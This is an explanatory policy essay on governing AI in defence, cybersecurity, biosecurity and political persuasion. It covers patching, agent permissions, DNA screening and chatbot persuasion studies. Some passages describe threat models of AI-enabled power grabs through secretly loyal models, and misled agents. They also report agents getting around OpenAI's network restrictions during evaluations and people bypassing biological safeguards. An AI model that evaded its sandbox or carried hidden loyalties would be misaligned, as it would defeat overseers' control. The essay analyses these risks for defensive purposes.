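Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that it opposed systems that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", a standard about as flexible as the American one. A treaty, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, also requires Britain to review new weapons for legality. The United States hasn't ratified the treaty and reviews weapons under its own policy, which a future administration could change more easily.

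British legislators probably see less than American ones. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can examine secret material, but its work centres on the intelligence agencies, and the committee that covers defence has no comparable right of access. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to define autonomous weapons, partly so that Parliament could hold it to account, but the government declined. A British officer would be in much the same position as an American one if a minister gave an improper order that looked lawful on paper. The EU would add little protection for citizens of its member states, because its AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

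### Could AI help a few people seize power?

Some researchers worry much more about deliberate abuse than about error. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could let a small group take over a country by replacing the many people whose cooperation rulers have always needed. AI systems might obey orders that those people would refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners failed to seize power in Moscow after soldiers and security officers refused to storm the Russian parliament.

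A simple calculation illustrates the argument. If an unlawful order needs the cooperation of *n* people, and each independently refuses with probability *r*, the chance that everyone complies is:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

If carrying out an order takes 200 people and each has a 2% chance of refusing, the chance that everyone complies is less than 2%. If AI reduces the number of people needed to ten, that chance rises to about 82%. These figures are invented, and they overstate the protection that comes from needing many people, since soldiers influence one another and an order can succeed even if several refuse. But they show why replacing people with machines could matter even if the machines make fewer mistakes.

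Davidson and his co-authors describe several routes to such a takeover. A head of state could openly demand AI systems that are personally loyal, someone could hide a secret loyalty in a model, or a small group could gain sole access to the most powerful systems. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei raised a related fear and called for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". The company he runs could itself gain dangerous influence over a government, so his concern is also a reason to limit suppliers.

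The June memorandum offers some protection against suppliers. Its rule against secret changes makes it harder for a company's leaders to turn military systems against the government, and buying from several companies makes it harder for any one of them to control the army's AI. Neither measure protects against a president or defence secretary who lawfully controls all the systems and misuses them. The memorandum prohibits unlawful surveillance and censorship but gives nobody outside the government a right to enforce those prohibitions.

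An attempted coup would still need people to maintain equipment, guard buildings and run a hostile country afterwards, and elections, courts and rivalry between agencies would still matter. These are good reasons to think the danger is some way off in established democracies, but they become weaker as agents take over more of the work. Limits are also easier to set before a government depends on the systems.

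Developers could also train military models to refuse plainly unlawful orders, as soldiers must. But a model that wrongly refused an order during an attack could get people killed, and somebody would have to choose which orders it refused. If Anthropic or Hegseth chose alone, a few people would still hold the power. Congress could instead pass a law with a short list of orders that models must refuse, including orders to fire on peaceful protesters or to help a president stay in office after losing an election. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress and already audits secret weapons programmes, could then test whether the models refused them.

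## Cybersecurity: institutions as users of AI and as targets

Armed forces, banks and hospitals have to control their own AI and defend themselves against other people's. In cybersecurity these tasks overlap, because the same model can find security flaws for an attacker or for the institution under attack. Whether an attack succeeds depends largely on who finds a flaw first and how quickly everyone else acts.

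### From a flaw to a fix

Many serious cyberattacks rely on a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something its owner never intended. A programmer introduces the flaw by mistake, and it may go unnoticed for years. An honest finder tells the supplier, which writes a correction called a patch. Every institution that uses the software then has to install the patch. Attackers can exploit the flaw any time after they learn of it, and the patch itself may alert them to it.

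| Step | Who controls it | What testing an AI model can change |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw exists | The software supplier | Little, though a capable model can help the supplier find flaws before selling the software |
| Someone finds it | Anyone with enough skill or a good enough model | Whether attackers or defenders get the model first |
| The supplier issues a patch | The supplier, or volunteers for some free software | How much warning the supplier gets |
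| Institutions install the patch | Each institution | Nothing |

When software runs on the supplier's own computers, the supplier installs patches for every customer. A small clinic that rents its records system online may therefore get a patch sooner than a large hospital that runs its own.

Attackers have become much faster at exploiting newly disclosed flaws, and institutions are slower to fix them. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that attackers took an average of five days to exploit the flaws it studied in 2023, compared with 63 days in 2018 and 2019. In its 2024 report on data breaches, the telecoms company Verizon estimated that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of those already under attack. The following year, it found that organisations had completely fixed only 54% of the flaws in devices at the edge of their networks,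 taking a median of 32 days. These figures all predate Claude Mythos Preview, so attackers may now be even faster.

Suppose attackers begin using a flaw in a hospital's records system five days after the patch comes out, and the hospital takes 55 days to install it. The hospital is exposed for 50 days. If safeguards on the best AI models delayed the attackers by another 30 days, the exposure would fall to 20 days. If the hospital instead installed the patch in two weeks, the exposure would fall to nine days. Assuming, for illustration, a 1% chance of a break-in on each exposed day, the chance of at least one break-in is about 40% over 50 days, 18% over 20 days and 9% over nine days.

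The safeguards would protect every hospital that uses the same software, but only from attackers who need a model that has them. Installing patches quickly protects a single hospital, whether or not the attackers need such a model. Neither helps much if attackers find the flaw before the supplier does, since there is no patch to install. The hospital then has to rely on measures that limit the damage, such as backups and separate networks for its most important equipment.

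### Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it to selected defenders instead of putting it on general sale. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

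The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found a flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Giving software suppliers the model first was sensible, because one fix by Microsoft can protect a great many institutions that have no access to the model.

Six weeks later, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws (those rated high or critical in severity), according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model had also helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the table shows the results.

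| Open-source flaws by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Serious, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of those, real | 1,587 |
| Of those, real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Of those, patched | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that nobody had checked, because certain maintainers asked for reports directly.

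Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. One reason is that the industry usually allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Anthropic also thinks it missed some patches that maintainers released without an announcement. Maintainers were also overloaded. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The 75 finished patches protected only the users who installed them.

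Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class as the project's model but with safeguards, for general use. The defenders' head start is an example of Toner's adaptation buffer, and it lasts only until attackers get an equally capable model without safeguards.

OpenAI later took a similar approach. It said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would at first have access to the most powerful of those abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In both cases, the developer gave defenders extra time because of tests done before release.

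This kind of head start favours institutions that are already well defended. Since October, security teams have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access to its strongest models. A rural hospital with no security team has nobody to apply or to deal with the flaws a model might find.

### What Epoch AI concluded

Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos's ability to find flaws and develop working attacks that use them.

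There is strong evidence of a leap in AI's ability to develop cyberattacks. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for extensive searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

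Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws lies mostly in judging which ones are real and how serious they are. This is valuable to maintainers who have too many reports to check. The large improvement in developing attacks is worse for institutions, because it gives them less time to install a patch once a flaw is known.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. However, Quinn reported that the institute couldn't tell whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. Success against a simulated network therefore doesn't show what a model could do to a well-defended bank. Ordinary defences may still work well, which is a good reason for institutions to keep paying for them.

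### Too many patches

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to uncover weaknesses that organisations have neglected for decades. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, urged organisations to prepare for a surge of updates. They should start with systems exposed to the internet, according to National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’*.

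The order in which staff install updates matters because they can install only so many. Suppose a hospital's technicians can test and install 40 a month, and suppliers start to issue 100. After six months the hospital is 360 updates behind. If only 30 a month affect systems that outsiders can reach, and the technicians always install those first, the hospital can keep up with the most urgent updates while the rest of the backlog grows.

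Some equipment can't receive updates because its maker no longer supports it, as Whitehouse warns in a passage quoted by Check Point, a security company. A hospital can disconnect an old scanner from the internet, but staff may then have to transfer the images by hand until the hospital can afford a new scanner.

Updates can also break systems. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company that later became a Glasswing partner, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Although no attack was involved, airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations.

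An institution has to weigh the risk of installing a bad patch against the risk of a break-in while it tests the patch. Suppose 2% of patches would shut down a hospital's records system for a day, costing $1 million, and a week of testing would catch every bad one. Installing a patch immediately has an expected cost of $20,000. If the chance of a break-in during the week of testing is 0.1%, and a break-in would cost $10 million, waiting has an expected cost of $10,000, so the hospital should test first. If AI raises the chance of a break-in that week to 0.5%, the expected cost of waiting rises to $50,000, and the hospital should install the patch immediately.

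These figures are invented, but they show how faster attackers can make it rational to accept more outages. A hospital can reduce both risks by installing a patch on a few computers, checking them for a day and then updating the rest. It also needs a practised way to work without the records system in case an attacker or a bad patch stops it.

### The clearinghouse in Executive Order 14409

The US government has tried to organise some of this work. The June executive order, published in the Federal Register, includes a voluntary scheme for testing models. It also gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with help from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads civilian cyber defence. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them, and prioritise repairs and patches.

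The clearinghouse is a sensible response to the problem that maintainers faced in the spring. If ten companies scan the same program with similar models, they may send its two volunteer maintainers ten reports of one flaw. The clearinghouse could combine the reports and check them before anyone contacts the volunteers. But AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily, and the order doesn't allow the clearinghouse to require a hospital to install a patch.

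The order also directs CISA to help state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. It gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. These institutions need help more than the Glasswing partners do, but a tool that finds 300 flaws is of limited use to a hospital whose only technician lacks the time or help to fix them.

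The order makes rules compulsory only for the federal government's own systems, not for those of private banks or hospitals. It calls for binding directives from CISA, which apply to civilian federal agencies. A 2021 directive gave those agencies two weeks to fix most newly listed flaws that attackers were exploiting.

Funding is another weakness. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing funds and that the Treasury did not specifically request fiscal year 2027 money for the clearinghouse. It also warns that collecting sensitive information about models and threats in federal systems could attract attackers. A list of serious unpatched flaws would be especially valuable to them.

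### What British authorities expect

On 15 May the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement warning financial firms that frontier models can already hack better than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. The three authorities expect firms to act on board oversight, investment, vulnerabilities, outside suppliers, network protection and recovery from attacks. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) adds that firms must be able to contain attacks that are faster and more disruptive than before.

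The statement on AI resilience from the Bank of England, FCA and Treasury introduces no new regulatory requirements (Baker McKenzie, 2026), but it indicates how the FCA expects firms to apply existing ones. RegTech Analyst's headline, *Bank, FCA and Treasury set out AI resilience rules*, therefore overstates its legal force. British banks must already keep disruption to important services within limits they set themselves. If a bank ignored the statement and an attack then stopped its payments for a week, the FCA could say it had warned the bank.

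The NCSC's advice has even less legal force for most organisations, since the agency doesn't regulate them. Acora, an IT services company, calls installing patches within 14 days a "hard requirement". That is true for organisations that want certification under Cyber Essentials, a British security scheme, but the scheme is optional for most firms.

Officials and companies have issued increasingly urgent warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. In June, cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance told boards that "the timeline is not years, it is months", quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, gave a similar warning in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicted AI-powered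 attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years and criticised organisations for buying "tech on the cheap".

These are forecasts, and some of the companies sell the defences they recommend. But the Five Eyes agencies also gave boards a useful standard: leaders should be confident that their controls will perform in a real incident. A bank could test this by restoring its payment system from backups over a weekend. If the restoration took four days instead of the expected six hours, the bank would have found a problem that it could not have found by reading its policies.

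### Replacing weak encryption

A patch normally corrects a mistake in a program, but when the mathematical method behind the program is weak, institutions have to replace the method. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

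Replacements already exist. In 2024, NIST, the American standards agency, published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, a group of methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. The newly announced weaknesses do not affect those standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

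On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to switch to quantum-resistant encryption faster. It said they should list the encryption they use, replace unapproved methods and work out what to do with equipment that can't be updated (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). Three days later, eight technology companies also supported a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

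Some of the public reaction went beyond the evidence. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no sign that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to move quickly. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common families of encryption (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Yet the NSA's guidance suggests that larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, may serve as a stopgap (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

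Secrecy makes planning harder. A hospital that uses three encryption methods can't tell which to replace first if nobody will say which are weak. But publishing the details would also help attackers, so the companies have a good reason to withhold them. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, proposes briefing independent cryptographers and letting them speak. He also argues that carrying out major upgrades in a panic is expensive.

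Waiting has a cost even if nobody can read the encrypted data yet. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting such data to decrypt later. A rule associated with the cryptographer Michele Mosca compares three periods. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years an institution needs to change its encryption, and *z* the years before attackers can break the old method. Some of its data will become readable too early if:

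*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 30 years, switching to a new encryption method takes five years, and attackers will be able to break the old method 15 years from now. Attackers who copied records sent in the fifth year could read them for the last 20 of the 30 years they must stay secret. Finishing the switch in one year would protect records sent in the other four, but not those attackers had already copied.

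Official deadlines for moving to post-quantum cryptography are much later than the companies' own. An American executive order from June gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems, according to Matishak and Martin. Otto, however, gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole transition. Britain has kept its target of 1 January 2031 for the highest-priority work, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*.

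The new standards may not be permanent either. A few days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published separate research that weakened the mathematics behind two of them. Anthropic found no practical way to break the standards, but said it was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. NIST (2026) assessed the work and remains confident in the standards. Institutions should still move to them, but should buy systems whose encryption they can replace again without rebuilding the rest.

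Finding such weaknesses before anyone depends on a method saves a lot of work. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had helped Anthropic researchers weaken HAWK, a newer signature scheme, and attack a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. According to Anthropic, neither result affected systems in use. The December findings do concern cryptography in use, so testing warned institutions, but they still have years of work to do.

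Testers may find it harder to give such warnings in future. Soghoian, citing Reuters, writes that the NSA has halted the companies' AI cryptography research and proposed rules for future work. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A short pause to protect the details could be reasonable, but a long one would reduce defenders' chances of finding the next weakness first.

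### Agents inside the network

An institution's own AI agents also expose it to attack. An outsider who misleads an agent with access to a hospital's records can do harm without exploiting a flaw in the records software, so installing every patch wouldn't prevent it.

Limiting an agent's permissions can reduce the harm an attacker does by misleading it, though it can't stop the agent from being misled. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to remind patients of their appointments. The agent needs only the names, phone numbers and times for tomorrow's 300 appointments. If it can open all 400,000 patient records, a successful attacker might obtain all of them. If its access is limited to what it needs, the attacker can get only the details of those 300 appointments.

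A hospital that limits which records an agent may open has to enforce that limit outside the model. An agent that is only told not to open other records can still open them, but it normally can't if its account has no access to them. These barriers can have flaws, as OpenAI discovered when agents got around its network restrictions during evaluations. Institutions therefore also need logs and someone who will act on an alarm.

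A group of AI agents may be able to do things that no single agent's settings reveal. A bank might let one agent read email and another make payments, with neither allowed to do both. If the email agent can send instructions to the payments agent, an outsider who misleads the email agent may still be able to move money. The bank should check what its agents can do together and have the payments agent accept instructions only from approved staff.

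Agents that look for security flaws require particular care because they often need broad access. A bank can give such an agent a copy of its code on an isolated computer, with no customer data and no connection to live systems. Staff can then review the proposed repairs before installing them. This is slower than letting the agent repair the live system, so the bank may reasonably accept more risk when a flaw is urgent.

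If tight limits require staff to approve too many exceptions, staff may give an agent broad access just to get their work done. Permissions that expire after a few hours are a useful compromise, because staff can grant them for a particular task and don't have to remember to revoke them.

A supervisor could ask each bank how much an outsider could steal in an hour by controlling its most powerful AI agent. If a payments agent can send $40,000 at a time, twice a minute, the outsider could steal $4.8 million. A limit of $100,000 an hour, enforced by the payment system, would reduce that by about 98%, regardless of which model the agent used or how the outsider had misled it.

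## Biology and the information environment

A bank can cap how much an attacker steals because the money has to go through its payment system, and biology has similar bottlenecks. Somebody who wants to make a dangerous virus needs materials and a laboratory as well as advice, so suppliers, laboratories and funders can each refuse to help. Somebody making a false political video needs none of them, and the video can reach millions of people in an afternoon.

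### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories buy synthetic DNA by sending a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. For *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), the American think tank IFP and its partners compared this step with more than 200 other points at which someone could interrupt the making of a biological weapon, and none looked as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, gene-length pieces are hard to make without specialist equipment, and a DNA order reveals much more about the buyer's purpose than an order for a pipette does.

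To screen an order, the supplier compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so a match normally leads to an enquiry instead of ending the sale. Under the British guidance, suppliers verify the customer's identity for every order and ask for updated details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. For some organisms, they also ask for proof that the customer may legally have the sequence.

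Free software can check sequences quickly, so most of the cost lies in checking customers. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted checks cost $1.18 per customer and were at least as accurate as checks by a human reviewer, which cost $14.04. A supplier that adopted this method would itself be deploying AI, and somebody would need to find out how often its system approved the wrong customer.

The share of the gene synthesis market that screens its orders is hard to estimate. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who screen voluntarily, have long claimed to account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis. But a few large companies can account for most of the volume, and an attacker needs only one willing seller. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known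 suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify, though some of the others may screen without advertising it.

About 200 companies sell gene-length DNA. IFP places a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union, so laws in three jurisdictions could reach more than two thirds of these sellers. IFP wants over 80% of suppliers to screen orders, and 90% to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and each of them caught nine dangerous orders in ten, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would still have a 28% chance of getting a dangerous first order through.

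IFP therefore relies on deterrence and record-keeping as well as refusals. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. A would-be attacker who doesn't know which suppliers screen faces a similar risk. In IFP's model, raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, and the benefit grows quickly only above 50% or 60%. The comparison is imperfect because a car thief can look for an easier crime, while someone set on mass murder may accept a high risk of arrest. But that person still wants the plan to succeed, so the risk that one reported order could end it may still deter them.

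### The law in three places

Two decades of voluntary screening did not produce the coverage that IFP wants. In a June 2026 open letter, life scientists, technologists and former White House officials asked Congress to make screening mandatory (reported in GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026). Many suppliers also support a mandate, because companies that screen bear costs that their competitors avoid by not screening.

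| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | National policy of 5 November 2026 | Guidance of October 2024 | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 |
| Who would have to screen | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Nobody, since the guidance is voluntary | All companies that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU |
| Main penalty | Buyers lose federal funding, for up to five years | None | Up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue |
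| Position in early December 2026 | Taking effect in stages until October 2027 | Ministers considering a law | Not yet adopted |

The American policy is the most developed. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone receiving federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with NIST-verified software, report suspicious ones and keep records for at least eight years. New machines must not run any job the software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so universities have a reason to watch what their staff buy.

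Private laboratories, companies and individuals fall outside the rule. Suppliers may choose to screen everyone, but one that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for it. Biosecurity experts also told *Science* that the policy doesn't cover machines already in laboratories, and that it is unclear whether NIST will get enough money to do a large amount of work on a short timetable (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Certification is also in some tension with IFP's advice, because a public list of certified suppliers helps honest buyers but also makes it easier for attackers to find uncertified ones.

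Foreign DNA suppliers may follow American rules to keep American customers. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, estimate that the United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and think American requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders. That estimate applies better to a law covering the whole market than to one covering only federal grants. Still, IFP's researchers spoke to a German supplier that had bought better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

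Britain has been slower to legislate. In February 2026 a minister told Parliament that the government was still monitoring how many suppliers followed its guidance (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026). By August ministers were considering an amendment to existing law (The Star, *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, 2026). EU health ministers held their first debate on the main Biotech Act regulation in June (Agence Europe, *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*), and Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027.

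Laboratories and funders provide a second set of checks. A July 2026 White House policy restricts dangerous research on pathogens, and the director of the National Institutes of Health said it holds "researchers, institutions and funders" accountable for evaluating and reporting risks (Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026)). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the policy applies when a laboratory plans to build something dangerous that a computer designed. It generally does not cover the design work itself unless an entity of concern, such as a hostile country, takes part.

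The November policy likewise puts its duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of AI tools. These duties apply far downstream of the model, but they aren't quite deployer oversight. A DNA company can stop an attacker because it controls something the attacker needs, but it may use no AI itself and isn't the attacker's target. Biology is therefore good evidence for controls outside the model, but weaker evidence for having supervisors concentrate on how institutions use AI.

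### How much AI helps a novice

Demand for these controls has grown because AI models now answer biology questions well. In a 2025 test of practical virology questions, OpenAI's o3 got 44% right, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions matched to their specialities. The result doesn't show that a beginner could get or use the same help.

Experiments with beginners produce very different results depending on whether the task is written planning or laboratory work. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by giving small groups up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Experts scored the plans at an average of 25% for people who had only the internet and 63% for people who also had the model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's capability threshold.

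*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covered a wider range of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and some programming experience took on longer coding tasks. Participants with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9).

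The largest public trial in a real laboratory found much less. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked unguided on five tasks that modelled the making of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

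Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. There were too few successes to rule out a large effect in either direction, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

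Part of the gap between results on paper and in the laboratory comes from manual skill, which a chatbot can't provide. The models also made mistakes on the more specialised tasks, and participants with AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source.

This trial is reassuring evidence about the models of mid-2025, and it should make people cautious about treating a benchmark score as a measure of danger. It is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Anthropic has since judged that one of its models could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. Nobody has published a trial of the same size with current models, so it is hard to know how much of the gap remains.

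### When AI got past the screening software

AI can also make screening less reliable. In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening programs no longer recognised the genetic sequences that encode them. The researchers worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. They told suppliers and government agencies before publishing, and limited access to the details.

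The makers of several screening programs then updated them. On average, the updated programs caught about 97% of the designs that the researchers thought most likely to work. This is encouraging, because a handful of software makers could improve protection for many suppliers within months. But about 3% still got through, and the programs will need further updates as design tools improve. Basic coverage also matters more at the moment, because better software does nothing at a company that doesn't screen.

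### Why model safeguards still matter

Screening is also limited because synthetic DNA is not the only route to a dangerous pathogen, a point Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raised in the interviews that 王 summarises. A safeguard in the model can block help with any route, and it acts earlier, before the person has a workable plan.

Invented figures can show how screening and safeguards on models combine. Suppose that, of 100,000 people who tried to make a biological weapon, 5% could produce a workable plan, 90% of those could get the materials, and 5% of those could do the laboratory work. About 225 would succeed. If AI raised the share with a workable plan to 20% and the share who could do the laboratory work to 7%, 1,260 would succeed. Screening that cut the share who could get materials from 90% to 20% would reduce that number to 280, close to the original 225. If safeguards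 on the models then halved the share with a workable plan, 140 would succeed.

In this example, screening prevents many more attacks than the safeguards do. But one successful attack could start an epidemic, so the 140 matter more than the percentages, and it would be unwise to give up either control. The case for pre-release testing is strongest here.

Model safeguards fail too. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had got around its biological safeguards, though it did not claim that they meant harm. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. DNA screening still works in that case, provided the attacker has to order DNA from a company that screens orders. Gronvall would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against natural outbreaks as well. But vaccines take time to reach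 people, and during Covid some poor countries waited more than two years for enough doses.

### Persuasion experiments

Political persuasion has no checkpoint equivalent to the DNA order. A campaign, a foreign government or a teenager with an open-weight model can produce the text, voice and video of a message on one computer. Platforms, broadcasters and telephone companies come closest to being checkpoints, but they act later, when the message has to reach an audience. A campaign that makes its advertisements with AI is a deployer. Voters are the target whether the message comes from that campaign or from abroad.

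Two large studies published in December 2025 measured how well chatbots persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in which 76,977 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Talking to a chatbot shifted people's views 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word AI-written message.

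Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference. A chatbot optimized for maximum persuasion shifted people's views by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among those who had initially disagreed. About 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate. In one experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

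Before the 2024 American presidential election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 people talk to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

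These are large effects for political messages, but researchers measured them in people they had recruited to spend several minutes talking about politics, which most voters would not choose to do. The studies also measured what people said they believed or intended, not how they voted. For comparison, Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in 2018 and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections.

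Reach can matter more than persuasive power. Suppose that 1% of an electorate of one million talk to a campaign's chatbot, and it changes the votes of 4% of them. The campaign gains 400 votes, while an ordinary advertisement that reaches half the electorate and changes the vote of one viewer in a thousand gains 500. The chatbot would have much more influence if people already used it every day for other things, which is a reason to watch the companies that run popular assistants as well as the campaigns.

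Testing models before release helps less with persuasion than with biology. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small open-weight model to be about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so a campaign that wanted a persuasive chatbot would not need a frontier model. Many of the methods that make a chatbot persuasive also make it a good teacher or health adviser, so a developer can't remove them without making it worse in those roles.

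### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI heavily in the November 2026 American elections. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), which cites the journalism institute Poynter, put the spending at over 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That implies only about $60,000 in 2024, so the multiple is large partly because spending started so low. The $187 million is under 2% of the $10.8 billion in total spending that AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising, had projected for the election cycle. Republican-affiliated groups produced about 90% of the AI advertisements.

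Counting all campaign uses of AI together hides large differences. Some campaigns used AI to replace stock footage of a factory or a farm, which misleads almost nobody. Others made deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people, including one of a Texas Senate candidate delivering an invented monologue.

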